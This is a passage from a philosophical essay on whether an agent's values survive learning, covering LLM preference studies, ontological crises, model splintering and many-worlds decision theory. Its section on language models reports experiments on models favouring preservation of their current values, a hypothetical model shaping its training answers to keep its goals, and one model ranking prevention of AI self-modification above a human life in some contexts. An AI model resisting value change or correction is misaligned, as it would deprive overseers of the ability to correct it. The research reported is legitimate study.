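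Their example is eating escamoles for the first time. You enjoy them, so you conclude that you value them. Then someone tells you they are ant larvae, you feel disgusted, and you lower your estimate of how much you value them. When someone else says they are healthy, you raise it again, through ordinary reasoning and without any reward. You then realize that any insect in your mouth would disgust you, so you partly discount the disgust.

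Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Suppose you start with a 0.3 probability that escamoles go against your values, and a separate 0.5 probability that you have an automatic aversion to insects. Either would make you feel disgusted. Once you feel disgusted, the probability that escamoles go against your values rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46. If you then become certain that you have the automatic aversion, that probability falls back to 0.3, because the aversion would have produced the disgust anyway.

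If people work this way, someone who isn't sure what they value should welcome evidence about it, for the same reason that the keeper welcomed a free test for disease. They would resist a pill that changed their values, but not an experience that corrected their beliefs about what they value.

A commenter on the post objects that if you try something and find it disappointing, you have learned about that thing, not about your values. The commenter also thinks that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed, as wine does in a barrel, and that we needn't suppose a deeper value was there all along. Another commenter points out that people also say "I used to care deeply about X", which describes a change rather than a mistake.

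Wentworth answers by comparing rewards to a television that shows a computer-generated apple. No real apple exists, but viewers can still learn about the one on the screen. They will conclude that the television is faulty if half the picture suddenly turns blue, but that the picture has changed if the apple slowly turns into a different apple. Similarly, a lasting change in what someone finds rewarding can count as a real change of values, while a brief illness that makes singing feel pointless need not count as one.

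The commenter who raised the case of illness replies that, without a real apple, nothing determines what counts as a fault. Some people would gladly enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences, and others would be horrified. Each group could dismiss the other's reaction as an error in the reward signal. Wentworth agrees that the evidence may not settle such cases. He compares a person's values to the temperature in a statistical model of a gas, which remains slightly uncertain even if we know the speed of every particle. But the uncertainty in the gas is tiny, whereas the disagreement about the machine is over whether anything outside a person's own experience matters to them.

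Someone defending the five-step argument could use this view to say that the convert to utilitarianism had valued welfare all along and has only now realised it. But if we describe every change this way, nothing could ever count against the claim that values stay the same. Wentworth and Lorell's account suggests checking whether the convert still reacts to particular cases as she did before. If she does, and only sums up those reactions differently, then only her beliefs about her values have changed. If different things now please and upset her, her values have changed too.

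### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 language models of differing ability. They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They asked in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Then they looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers, giving each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

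P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each spread is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 92 per cent of the time.

Utility functions were a better fit for the answers of more capable models. These models also had fewer cycles in their preferences, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable.

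In an experiment on whether models favor keeping their values, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how the model ranked those futures. Larger models were more inclined to rank a future lower when it reversed a stronger preference. The researchers say this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. The trend could also arise partly because larger models answer more consistently. If a small model answers almost at random, its rankings can't correlate with anything, so a larger model may look more attached to its values just because its answers are less noisy.

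*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms these results. Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. When models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured one position. With tasks from various occupations, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The models also tended to pick shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones, such as writing metaphors, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

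In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. They took 100 outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They compared every step with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome gets better. On average, models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of comparisons, although they picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time.

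Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, either. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues warn that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so differences between the versions may not come from size alone. Their test also counts a single small dip as a failure. The models did well on a more forgiving measure of whether preferences mostly rise with each step.

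The preferences a model expresses can also depend on the context in which researchers ask about them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

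One of the unstable preferences was about keeping values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least.

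These findings fit together fairly well. Mazeika and colleagues mostly compared very different outcomes, which models seem to rank consistently. The rankings are much less consistent when the outcomes are similar or when researchers want exact exchange rates.

### Many models are not one growing agent

Even a perfect trend across these models would be weak evidence about whether an agent keeps its values as it becomes more intelligent. The models differ in their data, size and later training. In general, the large model in such a comparison never had the small model's values, so it could not have kept or lost them. The comparison is like studying six-year-olds and unrelated sixty-year-olds to find out whether the keeper's love for her tree had lasted.

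The growing similarity between models is hard to interpret for the same reason. Intelligence might push agents towards certain values, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training on overlapping data. Less noise in the measurements could also produce it. Suppose all models had identical underlying utilities, but random error made up half the variation in the small models' measured utilities and a tenth in the large models'. The small models' measured utilities would then have a correlation of about 0.5 with each other and the large models' about 0.9, without any convergence in their values.

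A better experiment would measure one model's preferences, teach it a great deal about unrelated subjects, and then measure its preferences again. Even this would test only what training does to a model. It wouldn't test the argument about the pill, which concerns what an agent does when it can foresee a change to its values and influence it.

To test Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals, researchers would need a model that knew its answers during training would shape its later values. If such a model chose answers that preserved its present goals, its behaviour would look like what they predicted, but its reason could still be unclear. It might care about those goals for their own sake, or it might care only about doing what its developers want. In the second case, it should accept new goals as soon as the developers change their minds.

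### Are these preferences cares?

A model that consistently chooses "A" when a researcher describes two outcomes has a preference in at least a minimal sense, but that preference may not affect anything else the model does.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They measured the models' utilities, which predicted about 94 per cent of choices not used in the measurement. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each one would fund. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

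The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort. The models also responded to the consequences of their work, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the lower win rate may show a trained aversion to certain requests.

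One reply is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. People who would love a cure for Alzheimer's disease might not write a better essay just because a stranger promised to fund a cure. The result still counts against treating a measured utility as a motive. The surface-account identifies valuing with a set of dispositions, and a disposition that appears only when someone asks "A or B?" is a small part of that set. The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are better candidates for values, because the models had to do the tasks they chose. But those preferences are about the models' own work, so they are little evidence of how the models want the rest of the world to be.

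Someone who holds the layer-account, on which valuing is an underlying state, might look inside the models instead. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a large model's utilities from its internal activity almost as well as from its answers. This shows that the model contains information about how it will rank outcomes. But that information might be there because the model has learned how people rank them, and a program can represent what its users would like without wanting it.

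Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had firmer preferences across all 500 outcomes. If these preferences were all terminal cares, they would also count against the claim that agents care about few of the things they have beliefs about. But an agent that valued very few things for their own sake could still rank many outcomes by their likely effects. In a separate test, the researchers found that larger models increasingly valued a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result, which is how instrumental care works. To count a model's terminal cares, researchers would have to offer it pairs of outcomes that differed in one respect but had the same consequences.

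## What happens to values when the concepts they are stated in are replaced?

When the orchard keeper noticed that beetles could have spots, every world in her model split in two, and both halves could keep the old world's utility. Other discoveries replace the old worlds instead of splitting them. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature. It believes temperature depends on how atoms move, so its goal is about atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, and its new model may not mention them. Its utility function hasn't changed, but the function still needs facts about atoms as input, and a model without atoms doesn't supply any.

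The example comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). This is the hardest case for the argument's fourth step, because values can stay the same as knowledge grows only if the old utility function still applies to what the agent now believes. If it doesn't, the agent has to translate the function first. Two agents with the same values could make the same discovery, translate differently and end up wanting different things. They can't use the argument about the pill to choose a translation, because an agent can't score a translation by its old preferences until it has decided how those preferences apply to the new world.

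An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own observations, such as a reward signal, because what it can observe stays the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a signal is only a stand-in for that. The keeper would agree, because she refused a pill that would have made her happily believe a dead tree was in leaf.

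### Translating between two models

De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The method has four steps:

1. Consider maps φ that turn each new state into a probability distribution over old states, paired with maps ψ that go the other way.
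2. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, translate the new state into old terms with φ, apply the old model's table, and translate the result back with ψ. Do the same in reverse, and compare the observations that the two models predict.
3. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total error.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

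The total error is

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Here it adds up the errors for all the states, and it is zero only if the match is perfect. The last step is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

where s is a new state and the sum runs over the old states t.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program that started from random maps between the old and new corridors and improved them step by step found several solutions. In the best of ten runs, each end mapped to the matching end, the second and fourth cells mapped to the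 two old middle cells, and the new central cell mapped to each of those with a probability of about one half. Under this map, the agent's utility in the new corridor is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give that cell a utility of 1 and the central cell about 0.5. The agent would be indifferent between standing in the centre and an even chance of standing in the second cell or the fourth. It is hard to say whether the agent wanted this all along, because its old model had no central cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

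### When two translations fit equally well

The keeper's old model has two states for the tree, alive (utility 1) and dead (utility 0). To find out which state it is in, she scratches the bark of a randomly chosen stem. She finds green underneath with probability 0.9 if the tree is alive and 0.1 if it is dead. Suppose it is winter, when the tree's condition doesn't change and all she can do is wait.

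She learns that some living trees have helpful fungi on their roots and some don't, so her new model has three states: alive with fungi, alive without and dead. A scratch shows green with probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. De Blanc's method maps both living states to "alive" and gives the three states utilities of 1, 1 and 0, so the keeper's value carries over intact. The total error is 1.39 rather than zero because translating "alive" back into the new model divides it between two living states.

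Now suppose the third state is different. The old trunk has died, but new shoots have come up from the roots, and half the stems are green. The method finds two solutions with the same total error:

| New state | Chance of green bark | Utility under one map | Utility under the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole tree alive | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Trunk dead, shoots from the roots | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
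| Everything dead | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total error** | | **1.91** | **1.91** |

The maps have equal errors because both models stay the same if we swap "alive" with "dead" and "green" with "brown". A map that divided the regrown tree evenly between "alive" and "dead" would have a larger error, 2.30, because an evenly divided state is harder to recover when translated back.

If protecting the shoots lowers the keeper's utility by 0.3, she should do it under one map and let them die under the other. More evidence could break the tie. If the shoots made up 51 per cent of the stems, the first map would fit slightly better, and at 49 per cent the second would. But it would be strange for her utility for the regrown tree to jump from about 0.1 to about 0.9 because of a small difference in how often she found green bark. Matching predictions can show her which old state the new one resembles, but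 she may care about something other than resemblance.

Some later work requires an exact translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear function that turns one ontology's description of a situation into another's. If one exists, any utility that is a weighted sum of the old features becomes a weighted sum of the new ones, and the translation determines the new weights. The keeper's trouble with the shoots is that nothing in her old description corresponds to them.

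### What do values point to?

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values are exposed to this problem from the start, because people mostly care about latent variables in their own world models. The keeper cares whether her tree is alive, which she infers from its bark and leaves, but she doesn't care about the bark for its own sake.

People can care about latent variables whose values they will never learn. In one of Wentworth's examples, you hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. In another, you pay to have your name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system, and you want the engineers to have included it even though you might never find out. In both cases, your values depend on the world, but you define them in terms of your own model, and those terms may not match anything outside it. Wentworth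 imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another world model, a latent variable corresponds to, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth mainly has in mind an AI that is trying to help a person. If the AI uses the person's world model, it will make the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own better model, that model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, notes in a review of the post that this is very similar to de Blanc's problem, with two agents instead of one agent that changes its world model.

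Wentworth thinks that "tree", unlike "ghost", corresponds to something in the world. An alien with a very different world model could notice that the same pattern recurs all over the Earth and that studying one tree reveals a lot about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but use different latent variables to make them. The theorem gives conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

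The temperature of a bath of hot water illustrates the two conditions. Once you know the temperature, reading a thermometer at one end doesn't help you predict the reading at the other end. You can also work out the temperature from either thermometer alone. Now suppose another agent explains the same readings with a different variable, and the two readings are again independent once that variable is known. You can still work out the temperature from either reading, and both must give the same answer. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so the other agent's variable must already determine the temperature. Any theory that fully explains why the thermometers agree therefore contains the temperature in some form, even if it has no word for it.

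This is a good reason to expect many familiar concepts to survive a change of theory, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. They also cite people's ability to talk to each other as evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts. But the theorem is least helpful to the keeper with the regrown tree, where she most needs help. In an ordinary orchard, she can tell from any large branch whether its tree is alive. On the regrown tree, a branch of the old trunk suggests that the tree is dead and a new shoot suggests that it is alive, so the second condition fails.

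Better predictions don't guarantee that an agent understands what it cares about any better, either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, discusses agents that are smaller than the world they live in. The true state of the world may not be among such an agent's hypotheses. The agent can still learn to predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, but its estimates of latent variables may be bad.

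### Demski and Kosoy

Abram Demski and Kosoy agree that an agent shouldn't need to know the fundamental physics of its universe to have preferences, but they disagree about what should replace a utility function over complete physical worlds.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski drops complete worlds and works with the desirabilities of propositions. He writes that "beliefs are for things you can think about", which gives tables and chairs the same status as quarks, since an agent infers all of them from experience. The keeper can therefore start with a desirability for "the tree is alive" and add propositions about cells or quarks later, without having to recalculate her old desirabilities from a list of fundamental particles.

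Kosoy replies in a review of the post that this offers "some hint of a solution at best". Demski would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how their desirabilities change with evidence, and then prove that agents who follow these rules do well. The keeper's shoots show what is missing. Suppose "the tree is alive" has a desirability of 1, and she comes to believe that it covers two cases, a whole tree with probability 0.8 and a regrown one with probability 0.2. Jeffrey's theory requires the desirabilities of the two cases, x and y, to average out correctly:

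0.8x + 0.2y = 1

She could value a whole tree and a regrown one at 1 each, or the whole tree at 1.1 and the regrown one at 0.6. Both choices are coherent, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't settle whether a regrown tree counts as alive.

Kosoy prefers to keep a utility function but define it over a "macroscopic" ontology, the one in which the agent's values make sense. The review of *The Pointers Problem* describes this design, in which the agent starts with a rough model whose states might be just "alive" and "dead", and a reward function r gives each state a number. The rough model leaves open much of how one state leads to another. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers comes with an interpretation map ι, which assigns each detailed state to a rough one in a way that fits the rough model's rules. The reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

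A hypothesis about cells and water pressure includes a rule for which arrangements of cells count as a living tree. If the keeper later adopts a hypothesis about quarks, that hypothesis will include its own rule. Her reward function stays the same however much physics she learns. Like de Blanc, Kosoy composes the old utility with a map from new states to old ones. But de Blanc's agent finds the map after its theory has changed and accepts an approximate fit, whereas Kosoy's agent considers only theories that come with a map.

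Demski objects that it won't be easy to write down the ontology people's values are stated in. For example, someone might value beautiful things whether or not anyone ever sees them, and it is unclear what kind of object that value is about. Kosoy agrees that human preferences would be hard to write out, but thinks something of this kind clearly exists. Kosoy also finds beauty in the abstract too ill-defined to be a fair test.

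Demski's more serious objection is that people use several ontologies at once. The same person may think about a forest as an economist in the morning and as a hippie in the afternoon. The two pictures contain different things, so the person can't combine them by giving each a probability. Fitting them together takes philosophical work, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this work ever ends with a fixed list of things for a utility function to be about. Kosoy answers that humans are only partly coherent. On this view, an AI that wanted to help people should learn how their preferences change over time, as it would learn any other fact about them, rather than try to derive the changes from a mathematical theory of rationality.

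Demski also worried that an agent with a rough model would fear every scientific experiment, since a model that leaves the microscopic details open can't rule out disaster. Kosoy explained that each of the agent's hypotheses fills in those details, and Demski accepted this.

The two also disagree about whether utility has to be computable. In Demski's example, you get 10 for ever pressing a button and −10 for never pressing it. No program can calculate the utility of a world in which you never press it, because after any number of days you might still press it tomorrow. But you can calculate the expected utility. If you start with a 0.1 chance of never pressing the button, and half of the remaining 0.9 falls on the first day, a quarter on the second and so on, your expected utility is 8. After three days without a press, it falls to about 0.6. Kosoy doubts that anyone needs preferences like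 these, and describes another way of timing the press that makes the expected utility impossible to calculate too. This dispute matters less for changing concepts, because the keeper's utilities of 1 and 0 don't raise this problem.

Kosoy's design supports the fourth step better, because it describes an agent whose values stay exactly the same however much it learns. It also counts against Gillis's conclusion, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, that a mind able to do pioneering science would have to be open to drifting values. Gillis assumes that only a certain flexible kind of mind can get through an ontological crisis, but Kosoy's agent gets through one without that flexibility.

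But the design still leaves the keeper a choice about the shoots. Two hypotheses could make the same predictions even though a regrown tree counts as alive under one and dead under the other. If she gave them equal weight at the start, no evidence could change that, and she would value a regrown tree at 0.5 forever. Kosoy lists hypotheses that observation can't tell apart as an open question. The agent also has to keep its first ontology. If that ontology contains spirits, every theory it considers must include a rule for which arrangements of matter count as spirits, even if spirits don't exist.

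### Refined concepts

How much a discovery disturbs an agent's values depends on what it does to the concepts those values are stated in. People valued water long before chemists found that it is H2O. The discovery refined the concept, but what people had been drinking was still water, so they could go on valuing it.

For cases like this, Yudkowsky proposes a rule called "rescuing the utility function". As Arbital states it, when X turns out to consist of Y, you should by default feel about Y as you felt about X. Learning that socks are only woven threads upsets nobody, because it is easy to see that the threads are the socks. It is harder to see how moving particles could be warmth, and harder still how neurons could be happiness, but the rule covers those cases too. One way to work out how to feel is to ask what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested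 that it was upsetting.

Arbital acknowledges that the rule has little support. Someone who valued warmth and is confused by the physics of heat could become an agent that values the motion of particles, or one that doesn't value warmth at all. Both agents would be consistent and neither would want to become the other, so consistency can't determine which one the person should become. Arbital appeals instead to the intuition that it would be silly to end up caring about nothing just because the universe isn't built the way our minds picture it. Most people will share that intuition, but an agent could lack it without making a logical mistake.

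Even a refined concept can leave some cases unclear. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, looks like ordinary water, but most plants that get nothing else will die. The keeper wants water only for the sake of the tree, so she can easily decide between the two by asking which keeps it alive. When she cares about something terminally, she has no further purpose to help her decide such cases.

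### Split concepts

An example on Arbital describes people who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing. When they learn that the two are physically unrelated, they might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warmth, or change how they feel about one of them. The default rule doesn't settle which, because what they valued has turned out to be two different things.

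Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the general problem "model splintering". Suppose an agent moves from one model to a more detailed one. A new reward function is a "refactoring" of the old one if the two agree in every situation the old model covered. The old reward function splinters if several natural refactorings disagree about situations that can now arise.

The keeper's phrase "my tree" splits into several meanings in this way. For sixty years, one tree had the right genes, stood by the gate and grew from the old trunk, so she didn't have to decide which of these mattered until a gale brought down the trunk.

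| | Same genes | Same place | Same trunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old tree before the gale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cutting from it in another county | Yes | No | No |
| A new variety planted by the gate | No | Yes | No |

Three utility functions, each based on one column, would have led to the same choices on every day of those sixty years. So her past behaviour can't reveal which one she had, and there may be no fact about which it was. The same thing happens in physics. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of a system equals the sum of the masses of its parts. In special relativity, the two can differ, so a goal about "total mass" could become a goal about either one.

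New detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the keeper learns to distinguish ten shades of green leaf, she can still tell which tree is hers. Armstrong's definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Without it, every goal would splinter at every moment, because we can always invent a function that agrees with the old one except about one tree nobody has seen yet. Armstrong limits the candidates to functions that are simple to define, and admits that "simple" is vague.

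Armstrong suggests that an AI should treat splintering as a signal to be cautious or to ask people what they want. Asking works well if people have a clear preference that the AI hasn't learned, but less well if the concept has splintered for them too, since their answer may then be a new decision. Armstrong also suggests keeping the world within the range where the different versions of the concept still agree. The keeper could prop up the old trunk, partly to avoid ever having to choose between its genes and its place. If the gale brings it down anyway, she will have to extend her old values, but she won't have to reverse any of them.

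### Empty concepts

Some concepts turn out to refer to nothing. Chemists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Arbital describes imaginary people who accepted this and came to believe that caloric was what made warmth good. When physicists show that heat is the motion of particles and that caloric doesn't exist, these people could despair, or look for whatever most resembles the fluid, perhaps electricity. Arbital instead recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the mistaken theory and applying those to the moving particles. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands, and then stopped believing in God, could go back to the moral feelings that the theory was meant to explain.

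Agents can return to an earlier value only if they held it before they made the mistake. Arbital's contrasting example is an alien species born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they find that she isn't omniscient, they have no earlier feelings to return to. They could decide to obey queens who merely know a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

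Even supporters of rescue give up some intuitions. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* tries to preserve ordinary moral thinking by comparing rightness to the number of apples on a table. No apple is labeled "six", but there are still six apples, people can miscount them, and taking a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add one. It holds that rightness could likewise be the answer to a far more complicated calculation. But it abandons the intuition that a valid moral argument should persuade anyone who makes no mistake, because such an argument wouldn't persuade a machine that wants only paperclips.

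Belief in souls can turn out to be empty in two ways, which affect an agent differently. Suppose the keeper had never cared about the tree, only about a spirit she believed lived in it. She thinks the spirit thrives with probability 0.9 if she sings to it and 0.3 if she doesn't. After reading some botany, she puts the chance that there is any spirit at 0.001. The chance that a spirit thrives is now 0.0009 if she sings and 0.0003 if she doesn't, so she goes on singing. An agent that cares about only one thing may behave exactly as before even when it is almost sure that thing doesn't exist, because it cares about nothing else that could change its choice.

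If she also cares slightly about fruit, and pruning during the time she would have spent singing is worth an extra 0.01, she will sing while she firmly believes in the spirit and prune once its probability falls below about 0.017. Her utility function has not changed, although to her neighbours it looks as if her values have. The same could be true of some people who lose their faith and devote themselves to other work. Others seem to lose their values along with the belief, particularly if they had thought that other things were good only because of God.

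The second possibility is that the concept of a soul makes no sense, so no possible world contains one. Then she can't act on a small chance that the spirit exists. "The spirit thrives" has probability zero, so Jeffrey's theory gives it no desirability. If she cared only about the spirit, she now has no reason to prefer one action to another. We could say her values are unchanged, since she hasn't replaced them, but they no longer rank anything that could happen. If she starts looking after the tree instead, she has either found an older attachment that her belief in spirits grew out of, or formed a new one.

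## When does a theory of value add up to normality?

Suppose the orchard keeper reads a new theory, concludes that her tree is only one of countless copies, and stops watering it. Most people would suspect the theory, or her use of it, before they accepted that watering had been pointless all along. The argument's fifth step makes a requirement out of that suspicion. To turn the requirement into a test, we have to fix three things before we look at what the theory implies:

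1. a list of familiar cases, in which the agent has learned nothing relevant to what she cares about
2. the old verdict in each case, meaning which option she should choose
3. how far the new theory may depart from those verdicts

If the list came later, the theory's supporters could fill it with cases the theory gets right.

A good measure of how far a new theory departs from normality is how much the agent would lose, by her old utilities, if she followed it. This is better than counting wrong verdicts, because some mistakes matter far more than others. If a theory favoured not watering in a drought, the keeper would lose 0.6, because the tree's chance of survival would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. If a theory favoured a slightly worse hose, the chance would fall only to 0.899, a loss of 0.001. If she allows a loss of up to 0.01 in any one case, only the second theory passes.

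### Betting when everything happens

The best-developed example comes from quantum mechanics. Suppose a physicist measures a particle's spin, and the result can be "up" or "down". The theory gives each result a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude, so up might have a probability of 0.7 and down 0.3. Experiments have confirmed predictions based on this rule to up to 13 decimal places, as Adlam and Barandes note in *Against Many Worlds* (2026).

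On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, both results happen, each in a separate branch with its own version of the physicist. The squared amplitudes remain as the "weights" of the branches, but if both results are certain to happen, there seems to be nothing left to bet on, and it is no longer obvious that the weights have anything to do with probability.

The familiar cases here are bets and other risky choices. Suppose someone offers the keeper a bet in which she wins $10 if the spin is up and loses $20 if it is down, and she values every dollar equally.

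| How she evaluates the bet | Up | Down | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One world, by probability | 0.7 × 10 | 0.3 × (−20) | +1 |
| Many worlds, by weight | 0.7 × 10 | 0.3 × (−20) | +1 |
| Many worlds, by counting one branch for each result | 0.5 × 10 | 0.5 × (−20) | −5 |

She should accept the bet under the first two methods and refuse it under the third. If she uses the weights, she will choose between bets exactly as she did when she believed in one world, so the interpretation passes the test. But she needs a reason to use the weights.

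David Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to prove that any rational agent must weigh quantum outcomes by their Born-rule probabilities. He defines the value of a game as the guaranteed payoff that the player would find as good as playing. He assumes that adding a fixed sum to every payoff adds the same sum to the value, and that the banker's side of a game is worth the negative of the player's side.

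Suppose a game has two branches of equal weight, and a banker pays the player $10 on up and nothing on down. If the game is worth V to the player, the banker's side is worth −V. With an extra $10 on both branches, the banker ends up with nothing on up and $10 on down, which is worth 10 − V. This is the original game with the payoffs swapped. Because the branches have equal weight, Deutsch treats the two games as equally valuable, so V = 10 − V, and V is $5.

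When the weights are unequal, Deutsch divides the branches further. A second measurement that doesn't affect the payoff can split the keeper's up branch into seven and her down branch into three, each with a weight of 0.1. She wins $10 in seven of the ten and loses $20 in three. Since the weights are now equal, she can take a plain average, (70 − 60) ÷ 10 = 1, the same value the Born rule gave. He handles weights that aren't fractions by bounding them between fractions slightly above and below them.

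Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replaced this with a theorem that has explicit axioms. Some are standard, such as that preferences must be transitive. The more distinctive ones include these:

- The agent doesn't care about branching in itself, if it changes nobody's reward.
- Her preferences depend only on the physical state that her acts produce.
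- She doesn't now prefer that her future selves act against the preferences they will have.

An agent is offered two bets on an equal-weight measurement, one that pays on up and one that pays on down. After the payout, her future selves can erase all record of which result they saw. She can't object to the erasure, because it changes no rewards. Once the record is erased, both bets leave the world in the same physical state, so she must value them equally.

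The axioms of ordinary decision theory allow an agent to give heads a probability of 99/100 on an apparently fair coin, and most theorists add a rule that people should match their beliefs to the chances they know. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) points out that in the many-worlds argument, by contrast, the physical state fixes the probabilities.

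### Weights as care

If the keeper is certain that both results will happen, it is unclear what the number 0.7 measures. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that it measures how much the keeper cares about the future self who sees up. Greaves thinks the keeper has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, because she knows that she will see up and that she will see down.

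In Greaves's example, you can sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. If olives are worth −1 and chocolate +1, and the spin-up successor has a weight of 0.7 and the spin-down successor 0.3, signing is worth −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so you shouldn't sign. Greaves explains this by saying that you care more about the successor who would get the olives.

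On this reading, when the keeper accepts many worlds, a number that described her beliefs now describes what she values, though her bets stay the same. A theory can therefore pass the test while changing what counts as an agent's beliefs and what counts as her values.

Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, tries to keep a place for uncertainty. If the keeper shuts her eyes during the measurement, there will be two of her afterwards, and neither will know the result until she looks. Saunders also has an argument that doesn't need uncertainty. People buy insurance because they can't prepare for just one future. Someone who knows that her house will burn down in some branches is in the same position, because anything she does beforehand carries over into every branch. So it makes sense for her to give up a little in the good branches to help herself in the bad ones.

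The list of familiar cases should also include scientific reasoning. Physicists believe quantum mechanics because results occur about as often as it predicts, but on the many-worlds interpretation every possible sequence of results occurs in some branch. Greaves suggests that degrees of care can replace probabilities here too. If an agent bets according to her degrees of care but changes her confidence in theories by a nonstandard rule, a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets that she would accept and that would lose her money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who treats the results as irrelevant and never changes her confidence.

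### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Some people think the keeper should count branches instead. Her two successors are equally real, and neither can feel how much weight her branch has, so it seems arbitrary to care more about one of them. Greaves calls this view Egalitarianism.

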